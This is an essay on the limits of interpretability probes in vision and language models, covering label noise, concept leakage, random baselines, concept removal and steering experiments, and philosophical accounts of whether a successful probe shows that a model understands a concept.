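These results needn't conflict with the poor colour probes in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, which had only 16 examples per answer. The two studies also measure different things. A probe that detects taxis instead of yellow can reach its best accuracy quickly if most yellow objects are taxis in both the training and test sets. So the 97.3%, which shows that accuracy levels off early, doesn't establish that the probes learned the right concepts.

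To test the effect of wrong labels, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues reversed a random 20% of the training labels. Accuracy fell by 9.3% relative to probes trained on clean labels, and the drop was much larger when more than 30% of the labels were wrong.

Real errors did more harm. The team relabelled eleven attributes for part of the CUB bird collection, counting an attribute as present only if it was visible. By this standard, 18.2% of the original labels were wrong, and training on them reduced accuracy by 13.1%. 93.4% of the wrong labels marked an absent attribute as present. Since the team had drawn equal numbers of images originally marked "present" and "absent", about a third of the "present" labels must have been wrong.

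If label errors all wrongly mark a concept as present, the probe learns to predict it too often. Random errors in both directions don't change the best prediction as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, so they mainly make it harder to learn from few examples. The overall error rate is therefore not enough to judge a set of concept labels.

The study also supports Laina and colleagues' choice to test networks on photographs from the networks' own training set. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues could test this in two settings, traffic signs and artificial pictures of trains, and found that training probes on images from a network's training set had no significant effect on the probes' accuracy. But both settings are much simpler than ImageNet, and the probes were always tested on new images.

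### Leakage through concept scores

When the concepts are inputs, as in a reverse probe or a concept bottleneck model, the concept scores can contain information beyond the concepts they are named after, which researchers call *leakage*.

Suppose a model gives the concept "dog" a score of 0.9 for beagles and 0.8 for poodles. Both scores mean "yes", but a label predictor can use the difference to identify the breed. Someone who sees only the concept's name would wrongly conclude that knowing an animal is a dog is enough to tell a beagle from a poodle.

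In 2021, Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. They trained a network to score whether a digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, then used only these two scores to predict whether other digits were odd or even. None of those digits is a 4 or a 5, so the correct labels for both concepts are always "no" and can't help with this task. The predictions were still better than chance. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 2 does, so the scores contain clues to which digit it is.

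Two groups proposed measures of leakage in 2025. Makonnen and colleagues measured how much the scores reveal about the label beyond what the true concepts reveal. If Ĉ stands for the scores and C for the true concepts, this is

leakage = I(Ĉ; Y | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, Ĉ)

In the dog example, C is "yes" for every photograph, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty between two equally common breeds. The scores remove all of it, so the leakage is 1 bit. Estimating leakage requires training a classifier, and the group found that the choice of classifier affected how stable the results were.

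Parisini and colleagues proposed separate measures for leaked information about the label and leaked information about other concepts, as when the score for "wing colour" also reveals the shape of the beak.

Laina and colleagues convert their experts' outputs to yes/no entries, which removes the graded scores. But the experts' mistakes can still carry information about the image. If an expert often detects a sausage in photographs of dachshunds, the entry "sausage" helps to identify the breed.

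### Why random words can predict labels

A list of concepts can predict labels well even if the concepts' names are meaningless. In 2023, Yan and colleagues classified pictures with CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits a picture. They first used thousands of descriptions that a language model had written for the classes, then replaced these with random words. On eight datasets, large sets of random words performed almost as well.

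Linear algebra explains why. CLIP converts a picture into a vector z of D numbers and each word into another vector of the same length. The score of a word is the product of the two vectors, so the scores for n words are

a = R z

where each row of the matrix R is the vector of one word. If R contains at least D linearly independent rows, the scores determine z exactly:

z = R⁺ a

A linear classifier W on the original vector gives the same results as the linear classifier W R⁺ on the word scores, where R⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of R. For example, if D is 2 and two random words have the scores z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂, half the sum of the scores is z₁ and half their difference is z₂. The words only provide directions along which to measure the vector, so their meanings don't matter.

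Yes/no entries lose much of this detail, but a long list can make up for it. Ten entries can distinguish up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups of photographs, and the expert models supply 1,343 entries.

High accuracy from a long list of machine-made concept scores is therefore evidence that the scores contain information about the pictures, but not that this information is about the concepts the scores are named after. This caveat applies to both the 46.8% accuracy for ImageNet labels and the reverse-probe scores, because the expert models' entries could in principle encode a general description of the photograph.

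A random list would provide a baseline. A researcher could choose 1,343 random directions in the space of the expert models' internal vectors and mark "yes" for the photographs that lie furthest along each one. Each random entry should be "yes" as often as the real entry it replaces. The same linear probe would predict the labels or the clusters from this list. If it did nearly as well as with the real list, the names of the concepts would explain little of the score. Laina and colleagues report no such comparison.

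This objection applies less to the French horn and hockey puck examples, because they depend on a few named concepts that readers can check against the pictures.

### When similar networks supply the labels

An expert model and the network under study may make the same mistakes, because both are neural networks. The experts for places, materials and textures use a ResNet-50, the same design as most of the networks in the ranking.

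Mistakes are harmless in one respect if they are random. Let C be the concepts really present and Ĉ the experts' answers. If the mistakes are unrelated to the clusters once C and Y are known, the data processing inequality gives

I(K; Ĉ | Y) ≤ I(K; C | Y)

Random mistakes can then only lower the measured information. If a yes/no concept is present in half the photographs, two clusters that match it perfectly share 1 bit with it. If the expert is wrong 20% of the time, both when the concept is present and when it is absent, the clusters would appear to share only 0.28 bits.

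The result can be too high if the expert and the network under study share a mistake. Suppose the expert reports snow whenever a photograph has a white background, and the network puts French horns with white backgrounds in a separate cluster. If half the horns have white backgrounds and none of the photographs contain snow, the clusters carry no information about snow. The reverse probe would still measure one bit and describe the cluster as "French horns in snow".

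Laina and colleagues reply that the experts' noise is comparatively small. But shared mistakes follow the same pattern as the clusters, so even a small amount of such error could account for a small gain, such as the 0.2 to 0.3 points that scenes and materials add for MoCo-v3.

They recognise that the experts are imperfect, so they also inspect the clusters by eye. This guards against errors in their examples better than in their averages, because nobody can inspect all the photographs behind a change in NMI.

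Human annotations would be a better check. A partial set already exists for the horn players, because Yang and colleagues had crowd workers correct ImageNet's face annotations. A researcher could replace the expert's entry for "human face" with these annotations and repeat the test. If the clusters of horns still differed in how often they show faces, mistakes shared with the expert could not explain the difference.

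The text datasets of Abdelwahab and colleagues need a similar check. GPT-4o both wrote and relabelled the passages, so what counts as ambition in these datasets may differ systematically from what a person would call ambition. The manually labelled passages limit this risk, though up to 10% of the labels could still be wrong.

### The drop on ObjectNet

Laina and colleagues also tested whether their probes work on unfamiliar photographs from ObjectNet, which show household objects in unusual positions, from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds. They kept the clusters and probes from ImageNet, assigned each ObjectNet photograph to an existing cluster, and ran the experts on it. They then tested whether the old probe could predict the cluster from the experts' answers. They left out the ImageNet labels because many ObjectNet categories don't have one.

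| Network | NMI on ImageNet | NMI on ObjectNet | Correct clusters on ImageNet (%) | Correct clusters on ObjectNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2 | 60.1 | 26.7 | 40.3 | 12.7 |
| MoCHi | 59.9 | 25.7 | 41.0 | 12.6 |
| SwAV | 62.8 | 26.4 | 45.7 | 17.7 |
| OBoW | 64.8 | 27.5 | 46.9 | 12.2 |
| DeepCluster-v2 | 63.3 | 26.8 | 47.2 | 19.7 |
| SeLa-v2 | 62.9 | 25.3 | 47.6 | 20.6 |

NMI falls from about 60–65 to about 25–27, and AMI falls from 50–56 to 16–19. Laina and colleagues attribute the drop to a difference between the two kinds of photograph, and say the ranking stays roughly the same except for OBoW. This is true for the share of correctly predicted clusters, where OBoW drops from third place to last, but by NMI, OBoW stays first and SeLa-v2 drops from third to last.

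At least three things could have caused the fall. The experts may make more mistakes on unusual photographs, and the networks may sort such photographs less consistently. The probes may also have learned associations that hold in ImageNet but not in ObjectNet. For example, a probe might learn from ImageNet to link a cluster of cooking pots with "kitchen", and then fail on a photograph of a pot on a bed.

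The test changes all three at once, so it can't show which matters most. Two further experiments would help:

- Annotating a sample of ObjectNet by hand and giving these annotations to the old probes. A higher score would point to the experts' mistakes.
- Training new probes on ObjectNet with the old clusters. If these scored much higher, the associations between concepts and clusters must have changed.

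In the Places-365 test described earlier, where the team fitted new clusters and probes and used the true place labels, NMI was between 54 and 58. So the networks can group unfamiliar photographs in ways that the concepts describe. The higher scores suggest that part of the ObjectNet drop comes from reusing the clusters and probes, although Places-365 may also be an easier dataset. A concept that predicts a cluster on ImageNet may not describe that cluster on other datasets.

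### Concepts that a probe misses

A low score can be as misleading as a high one. The simplest cause is a concept missing from the list. For example, Laina and colleagues did not add experts for fine distinctions such as animal species because ImageNet's labels already include many of them. A network might separate species that are covered by neither the labels nor the experts, and the probe would treat the difference as unexplained.

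A researcher can estimate how much structure a list leaves out by clustering the same representation twice from different starting points. If the second set of clusters predicts the first much better than the labels and concepts do, the representation contains stable groups that the list doesn't describe. If it predicts the first no better, much of the unexplained part may come from arbitrary K-means boundaries.

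A network can also represent a concept in a form that a linear probe can't use, like colour in the earlier example of squares and circles. This may be more common in small networks. When de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues made some of their classifiers smaller while keeping accuracy on the main task nearly constant, probe accuracy fell by up to 3.9%. They suggest that a small network has to compress its representations, which makes each concept harder to read. A probe that could choose units from several layers was mostly unaffected, so the information was still in the network.

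Rare concepts are also difficult to probe because they have few training examples. The dataset in *Decoder-as-a-Probe* has 927,000 annotations, but half of its concepts have no more than about 94 training examples. Even with a minimum of only 16 examples for training and testing, de Senneville and colleagues had to drop 50 of the 620 attributes. Their own method recognised yes/no attributes with 73.7% accuracy when its example pictures included the attribute, but 66.7% when the pictures were chosen at random.

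Combinations are even rarer, which is one reason Laina and colleagues give for using reverse probes. But a reverse probe doesn't solve the problem when a property is rare within a class. If 1% of the 1,300 French horn photographs show a child, only two or three of those 13 photographs are in the held-out fifth. As with the horn players, an average over 1,000 classes would hide even a perfect separation.

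The best remedy is to collect more examples of the rare concept. A researcher can then train the probe on equal numbers of photographs with and without the concept and report the result for that concept alone.

### A checklist

1. Give the benchmark label to both probes, and add any other property that often accompanies the concept.
2. Include test photographs where the concept appears without its usual companions, and the companions without the concept.
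3. Run the same probe on an untrained network of the same design.
4. Shuffle the concept among photographs with the same label, and subtract any gain that remains.
5. If a long list of concepts serves as the input, compare it with a random list of the same length.
6. Check a sample of the concept labels by hand, and count false "yes" and false "no" answers separately.
7. Repeat the test on photographs from another source, with concept labels that don't come from a similar network.
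8. Before concluding that a concept is absent, check the number of examples and try a more flexible probe.

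## Does a successful probe show that the model understands the concept?

Laina and colleagues write that a representation might understand the concept of "red apple" without necessarily understanding "red" and "apple". By "understand" they mean only that a probe can predict the combination from the representation. They are right in that sense, since a network could cluster red apples together without representing red in a way that a linear probe can read. But the word implies more in everyday use, where we would hesitate to say that a child understands "red apple" if she couldn't tell a red car from a green one.

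### Red apples and red cars

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a standard for understanding a concept in 1982, which he called the generality constraint. Someone who can think that an apple is red and that a car is green must also be able to think that the apple is green and the car is red. On this view, having the concept "red" means being able to combine it with any other suitable concept.

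A cluster of red apples is not enough to meet this standard. A fruit sorter might recognise Red Delicious apples at a glance but have no general idea of colour. She would have a single concept for these apples, and we need two words for it only because English names colours and fruits separately. Likewise, a reverse probe describes a cluster as "red" and "apple" because the concept list has separate entries for them.

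We can test whether a network represents the two parts separately. If "red" makes the same contribution to every object, then

f(red apple) − f(green apple) ≈ f(red car) − f(green car)

A linear colour probe trained only on apples would then also work on cars. In the harder layout of coloured squares and circles described earlier, a colour probe trained on the squares would be wrong about every circle. With real photographs, a researcher could leave all red cars out of the probe's training set and test whether the probe classifies them as red.

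A network that passes this test represents concepts in a form that allows them to be recombined, but the probe does the recombining, so the network itself may never do it. A network that fails may still have learned something about the concept. Similarly, an animal that recognises ripe berries and eats only those seems to grasp something about them, even if it can't recognise their colour in anything else.

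### Four claims about one concept

It helps to separate four claims that a successful probe might seem to support. For the French horn player they are:

| Claim | Meaning | Relevant experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The representation carries information about the player beyond the label | Any probe that predicts the player better with the representation than with the label alone |
| Readable | A simple rule can extract this information | The same comparison with linear probes |
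| Used | The network's output depends on the information | Removing or changing the information and measuring the output |
| Understood | The network applies the concept correctly to new cases and combines it with other concepts in different tasks | No single experiment, but tests of use across many tasks and combinations |

The claims become more ambitious from top to bottom, but a claim doesn't always imply every claim above it. A network can only use information that is present, but it may use information that no linear probe can read, because its later layers aren't limited to linear rules.

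Whether a network uses a concept also depends on the task. Most of the networks that Laina and colleagues ranked don't output a category, so a researcher has to choose what to measure. This could be the network's success at its training task, such as matching two altered copies of a photograph, or the answers of a classifier added later. Information about the player might affect how well the network matches copies without affecting the classifier's answers.

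In BioCLIP 2, the network trained on species names, a difference between males and females doesn't affect the species scores if it is perpendicular to every label vector. The same reasoning applies to any classifier that ends in a linear layer. Suppose a probe reads "person" along the direction w. To remove this direction, we subtract the part of the representation that lies along it:

f′(x) = f(x) − [(w · f(x)) / (w · w)] w

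Removing the direction w changes no class score if w is perpendicular to the weights of every class, even though the probe could detect "person" perfectly beforehand.

Concepts that labels leave out are especially likely to be readable by a probe but unused by the network, because training on the labels rarely rewards the network for using them.

### Information that a task doesn't need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) set up a task in which a concept could not help a network. Their models classified pairs of sentences by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers trained one set of models only on examples in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it couldn't help these models classify the pairs.

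They then trained probes to tell past from present tense in other sentences, where guessing is right half the time. For comparison, they probed models trained on equally many examples with varied tenses:

| How the model represents a sentence | Probe accuracy after training on varied tenses (%) | Probe accuracy after training on past tense only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of its word vectors | 82.4 | 82.2 |
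| Recurrent network, average over words | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Recurrent network, maximum over words | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| Recurrent network, last state | 80.4 | 78.4 |

Probes for singular and plural subjects and objects gave similar results. The researchers also split the data so that no word associated with the probes' answers appeared in both the training and test sets, so the probes couldn't succeed by memorising verbs.

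The automatic rule for selecting past-tense sentences agreed with the probing dataset's labels only 89% of the time, so a few sentences in other tenses probably ended up in the training data. These few sentences seem unlikely to explain why the accuracies were so close to those of the comparison models.

Much of the information about tense came from the word vectors the models started with, which an earlier model had learned from other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead and trained on the full dataset, accuracy for tense dropped from 75–84% to 60–63%, which is still above chance. In experiments with artificial data, they found that models encoded a property well above chance even when it was random noise with respect to the task.

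A probe may succeed on an image classifier because of the classifier's starting weights or its input, rather than anything the classification task required. BioCLIP 2, for example, started from CLIP.

### Removing a concept

To find out whether a model uses a concept, researchers can erase it and see what happens. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words:

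1. Train a linear classifier to predict a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's vectors for individual words.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier relies on, as in the formula for f′(x) above.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered vectors and remove its directions too. Repeat until a classifier does at most one percentage point better than always choosing the most common answer.
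4. Pass the altered vectors to BERT's final layer and measure how often it still predicts the right word.

The procedure has to be repeated because a property can usually be detected in many directions. It removed 22 of BERT's 768 directions for the ends of phrases and 738 for grammatical relations such as subject and object.

Removing so many directions could damage the predictions whatever those directions represent. As a control, the team removed the same number of random directions. BERT's word accuracy was about 94% before any removal:

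| Property | Accuracy without the representation (%) | Probe accuracy (%) | Word accuracy after removing the property (%) | Word accuracy after removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
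| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Information about parts of speech matters for predicting words, since removing it hurt prediction far more than removing random directions did. A probe could find phrase boundaries well above chance, but this information apparently went unused, since word accuracy rose slightly when it was removed. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used it.

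The largest drop, for grammatical relations, is the hardest to interpret because the random removal caused almost as large a drop. In a second control, the team gave the model back the correct value of the removed property and retrained its final layer. Word accuracy returned to about 93% or more for the other properties, but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so the procedure must have removed other useful information too.

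The results also depend on how BERT is tested. For the figures in the table, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. With the word hidden, as in training, its accuracy was 57.7% before anything was removed. Removing information about phrase ends lowered that by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random directions, so BERT may use phrase boundaries slightly after all.

Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from removing each property. Six are too few to show that the two are unrelated in general, but the result for phrase boundaries is enough to show that a probe can succeed on a property the model does not use.

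A model may still use a concept even if removing it has no effect. The procedure erases only what linear classifiers can find, and later layers might use the rest. The model may also switch to other information when the concept is removed. For example, a classifier that normally uses the player as a clue to recognize a horn can still rely on the instrument's shape when that clue is missing.

An average over many inputs can also hide a large effect on a few of them. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues give the example of a language model that reads a short biography and judges whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It tends to answer yes for lawyers and no for painters, but its answer for accountants varies with gender. Removing gender would mainly change the answers for accountants, so the average effect would be tiny if the test contained few of them.

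Goyal and colleagues propose a way to find such concepts without labelling them in advance. The method assumes that changing a single concept can turn one kind of behaviour into another. On artificial data that satisfied this assumption, the concepts it found correlated with the true ones at 0.89 to 0.99, compared with 0.60 to 0.86 for simpler methods. For a real language model, nobody can check whether the assumption holds.

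### Changing a concept

Researchers can also strengthen a concept, which they call *steering*. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses the best-known case, a direction that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The direction was active for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it, and it reached its highest values only when the bridge was present. When the researchers held the direction at ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge.

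Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that the model actively uses the direction to produce its output. The experiment shows that the direction can control the output. But it is weaker evidence of how the model uses the direction when someone asks an ordinary question about San Francisco, because a value of ten times the maximum never occurs in normal operation.

Steering may also change more than the intended concept. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this with artificial sentences that varied in voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment, and subject area. They trained sparse autoencoders on the representations of two small language models. Each concept was typically spread over about ten features, but most features responded to only one concept, so by the usual measures the autoencoders had separated the concepts well.

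The team then set the best feature for each concept to five times its maximum and measured

selectivity = |change in the intended concept| / Σ |change in each other concept|

For a standard autoencoder on the smaller model, the average selectivity was about 0.3, which means the unintended changes added up to more than three times the intended one. Those changes were summed over seven to nine other values, such as "past tense" and "science", so on average each moved roughly 40% to 50% as much as the target. Other autoencoders did better, but none averaged above 0.84.

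These side effects arose because each feature influenced several concepts by itself, not because the features interacted. When Mueller and colleagues steered two features together, the result was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects. A researcher who finds a direction that responds only to people therefore can't assume that changing it affects only how the model represents people.

The study has two limitations here. The team steered autoencoder features, even though the directions found by probes identified the concepts better. They also measured the changes with another probe, on the model's last layer, so some of the apparent side effects could come from that probe.

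### The same knowledge, used better

Two models can have nearly the same knowledge but differ in how well they use it. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) compared seven language models with versions further trained on pictures and text. All the tests used text alone.

In the main test, a model read a description of a scene, for example one with a dog, and answered questions such as whether the scene contained any mammals. It got credit only if it also answered correctly when the question was repeated with each of four wrong categories, such as fruit. Six of the seven models trained on pictures did better than the language models they were built from. Most of them scored close to chance when given only the questions, so they hadn't just memorised the answers.

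Qin and colleagues then compared the models' knowledge of categories. In most pairs, the two models did about equally well when asked directly whether, for example, a cat is an animal. The arrangement of concepts in their output vocabularies was also nearly identical within each pair, with correlations of at least 0.95. The team concludes that training on pictures improved how the models use this knowledge but left the knowledge itself largely unchanged.

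Another dataset gave a similar result. It tests whether a model that learns that a broad category has a made-up property applies that property to the category's members. The picture-trained version did substantially better in five of the seven pairs. This test comes closer than a direct question to measuring what we normally mean by understanding, because the model has to combine what it knows about categories with a property it has never seen before.

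A probe could have detected part of the difference between the models, but only if it was applied to the vectors for whole questions. In the one pair of models that the team examined in detail, a linear rule could separate questions with a correct category from questions with a wrong one more easily in the picture-trained model than in the other model. The knowledge was about equally readable from single words in both models.

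These comparisons are correlational, as the researchers acknowledge, so they don't show that the clearer separation caused the better answers. The models trained on pictures were also trained on more text, which could explain some of their advantage.

### Concepts that a model can put into words

Removal and steering tests usually treat use as a yes/no question, but a model may use a concept for one task and not for another. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, show this for several Claude models. For each word in the vocabulary, they find the direction in an intermediate layer that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later. They calculate

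J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

where h is the vector in the intermediate layer, h_final is a vector in the last layer at the same or a later position, and the average covers a thousand texts. Multiplying J by the matrix that turns the last layer into word scores gives one direction for each word.

To replace one concept with another, the researchers measure how strongly the vector points along each of the two word directions and swap the values. This leaves the rest of the vector unchanged and, unlike the Golden Gate experiment, doesn't require extreme values.

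For example, a model has to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The direction for "spider" becomes active in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the directions for "spider" and "ant" changes the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the answer that fits the new concept 54% of the time in the smallest of three models and 70% of the time in the other two.

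Only a small part of a concept's representation has much effect on what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues took the average vector for a concept, such as a sport, and split it into a part made of word directions and a remainder. The word directions accounted for 6–7% of the vector's variance. In a task where the model thinks of an item and then names it, swapping this part for another item's put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5%. A probe might therefore recognise a concept mostly from parts of the vector that have little effect on what the model reports.

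An experiment with passages in a particular language separates readable information from used information most clearly. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French":

| Task | Result after the swap |
|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Changes from Spanish to French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Changes from García Márquez to Victor Hugo |
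| Continue the passage | Still continues in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Still correct |

The direction for "Spanish" was active about equally often in all four tasks, but the swap changed the answers only in the top two. Continuing in Spanish also requires information about the language, so the model apparently has another representation of it for that purpose.

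The team also came close to testing Evans's standard. They swapped the model's representation of one concept for that of another, such as France for China, in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. If the model has one reusable concept of a country, the same swap should change all these answers correctly. Across sixteen types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the correct change in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the team doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The failures are hard to interpret because the model may represent those concepts in directions that the method misses.

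The method can't show how concepts combine, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. It might list "red", "apple", "green" and "car" as active, but the list would be the same for a red apple beside a green car and a green apple beside a red car. Understanding "red apple" as a combination requires telling those two scenes apart.

Researchers can't run this experiment directly on the image networks that Laina and colleagues studied, because those networks produce no words. They could still test whether one change to a "person" direction has the right effect on several classifiers that use the same representation.

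### When does a network represent something?

Philosophers have proposed conditions, beyond correlation, that a pattern of activity must meet to represent something. In 2023, Jacqueline Harding proposed three for language models: the pattern must carry information about a property, the model must use this information to perform its task, and the pattern must be capable of misrepresenting the property. Beckmann and Queloz cite similar conditions from Yetman and Williams, who require a feature to play a causal role in the model's behaviour and to help explain the model's success.

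Probes test whether a model's activations carry information about a concept, and removing or steering a direction tests whether the model uses that information. Misrepresentation is harder to test. Suppose the "person" direction becomes active for a photograph of a French horn beside a shop mannequin. This is an error if the direction represents people, but not if it represents human shapes. We can't determine which one it represents from the correlation alone.

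One solution is to ask what function the direction has. A heart pumps blood and makes noise, but its function is to pump blood, because that is why hearts evolved. Mollo and Millière, whom Beckmann and Queloz cite, argue that training similarly selects a network's internal states for their effects, which gives those states functions. If training kept the "person" direction because it detects people, its response to a mannequin is a mistake.

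This account makes it harder to say that a model represents concepts that labels leave out. The past-tense models of Ravichander and colleagues encoded information about tense that their task could not have selected for. On this account, that information has no function in the task, so it can't misrepresent anything there, though it may have had a function in the training that produced the word vectors. A "person" direction in an ImageNet classifier might exist because it helps to recognise bridegrooms and scuba divers. Its function could then be to detect people or only to detect those classes, and the labels don't settle which. There is a stronger case that self-supervised networks represent people, since their training rewards them for recording whatever helps to match two copies of a photograph.

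The strongest objection to these conditions is that very simple devices meet them. The metal strip in a thermostat carries information about a room's temperature, the heating system uses that information, and the strip indicates the wrong temperature if someone holds a candle to it. Few people would say that a thermostat understands temperature. Someone who accepts the conditions can agree, because the conditions define representation, which is only one part of understanding.

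### Degrees of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz propose replacing the yes/no question with three kinds of understanding. They base these on the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected. *Conceptual* understanding connects different appearances of the same thing, such as a bridge in a photograph and in a sentence. *State-of-the-world* understanding connects concepts into facts, such as "Michael Jordan is a basketball player." *Principled* understanding means finding a rule that connects many facts.

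Their evidence for rules includes *grokking*, in which a model first memorises its training examples and much later suddenly starts to solve new ones. The model usually becomes simpler inside when this happens, which suggests it has replaced the memorised answers with a more compact method.

In this scheme, the French horn clusters are at most evidence of conceptual understanding. They show that a network treats many different pictures of horn players as similar, but not that it connects the player with the horn, for example by representing that she is playing it rather than standing beside it.

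A critic could reply that this standard for conceptual understanding is too low. An ordinary ImageNet classifier maps about 1,300 very different photographs to the answer "French horn", and the direction behind that answer plays a causal role. By this standard, the classifier would seem to understand French horns, even if it fails to recognize one photographed from behind. Beckmann and Queloz could accept this, since they claim only that such features work like concepts in some respects. They also stress that sophisticated mechanisms exist alongside crude shortcuts in the same model. But then this kind of conceptual understanding gives us little reason to expect a model to be as reliable as a person who understands something.

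### What do sceptics require?

Some sceptics hold that language models only reproduce statistical patterns. Beckmann and Queloz compare this view to Ned Block's 1981 thought experiment, in which a machine imitates intelligence by looking up every reply in an enormous table. The spider experiment is strong evidence against this version of the objection, because a table of only questions and answers would have no intermediate entry for "spider" to replace with "ant". A sceptic could instead argue that the model uses a more flexible set of shortcuts, but these become less like a table as they share more intermediate concepts that many tasks can use.

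Other sceptics would not accept any internal structure as enough to show understanding. In 2020, Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning, because meaning depends on how words relate to something outside language. Finding an "apple" direction in the model would not answer this objection, since the direction could reflect only how the word "apple" relates to other words.

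The objection is weaker against image networks. Light from a real apple produces a photograph of it, so a network that responds to the photograph has a causal connection to apples that a text-only model lacks. A sceptic may still insist that understanding an apple requires being able to pick it up, eat it or want it. Probing a photograph classifier could not settle that claim, which would require studying a system that acts.

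The most demanding view is that understanding requires conscious experience. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish experience from access, which is the availability of information for reasoning and report. They present their results as evidence of something like access in language models and take no position on experience. When they removed the most active word directions, the models described their own supposed experience in more mechanical language. The models' descriptions of what another person might be feeling changed in the same way, so the experiment is about how the models write about experience and isn't evidence of whether they have any.
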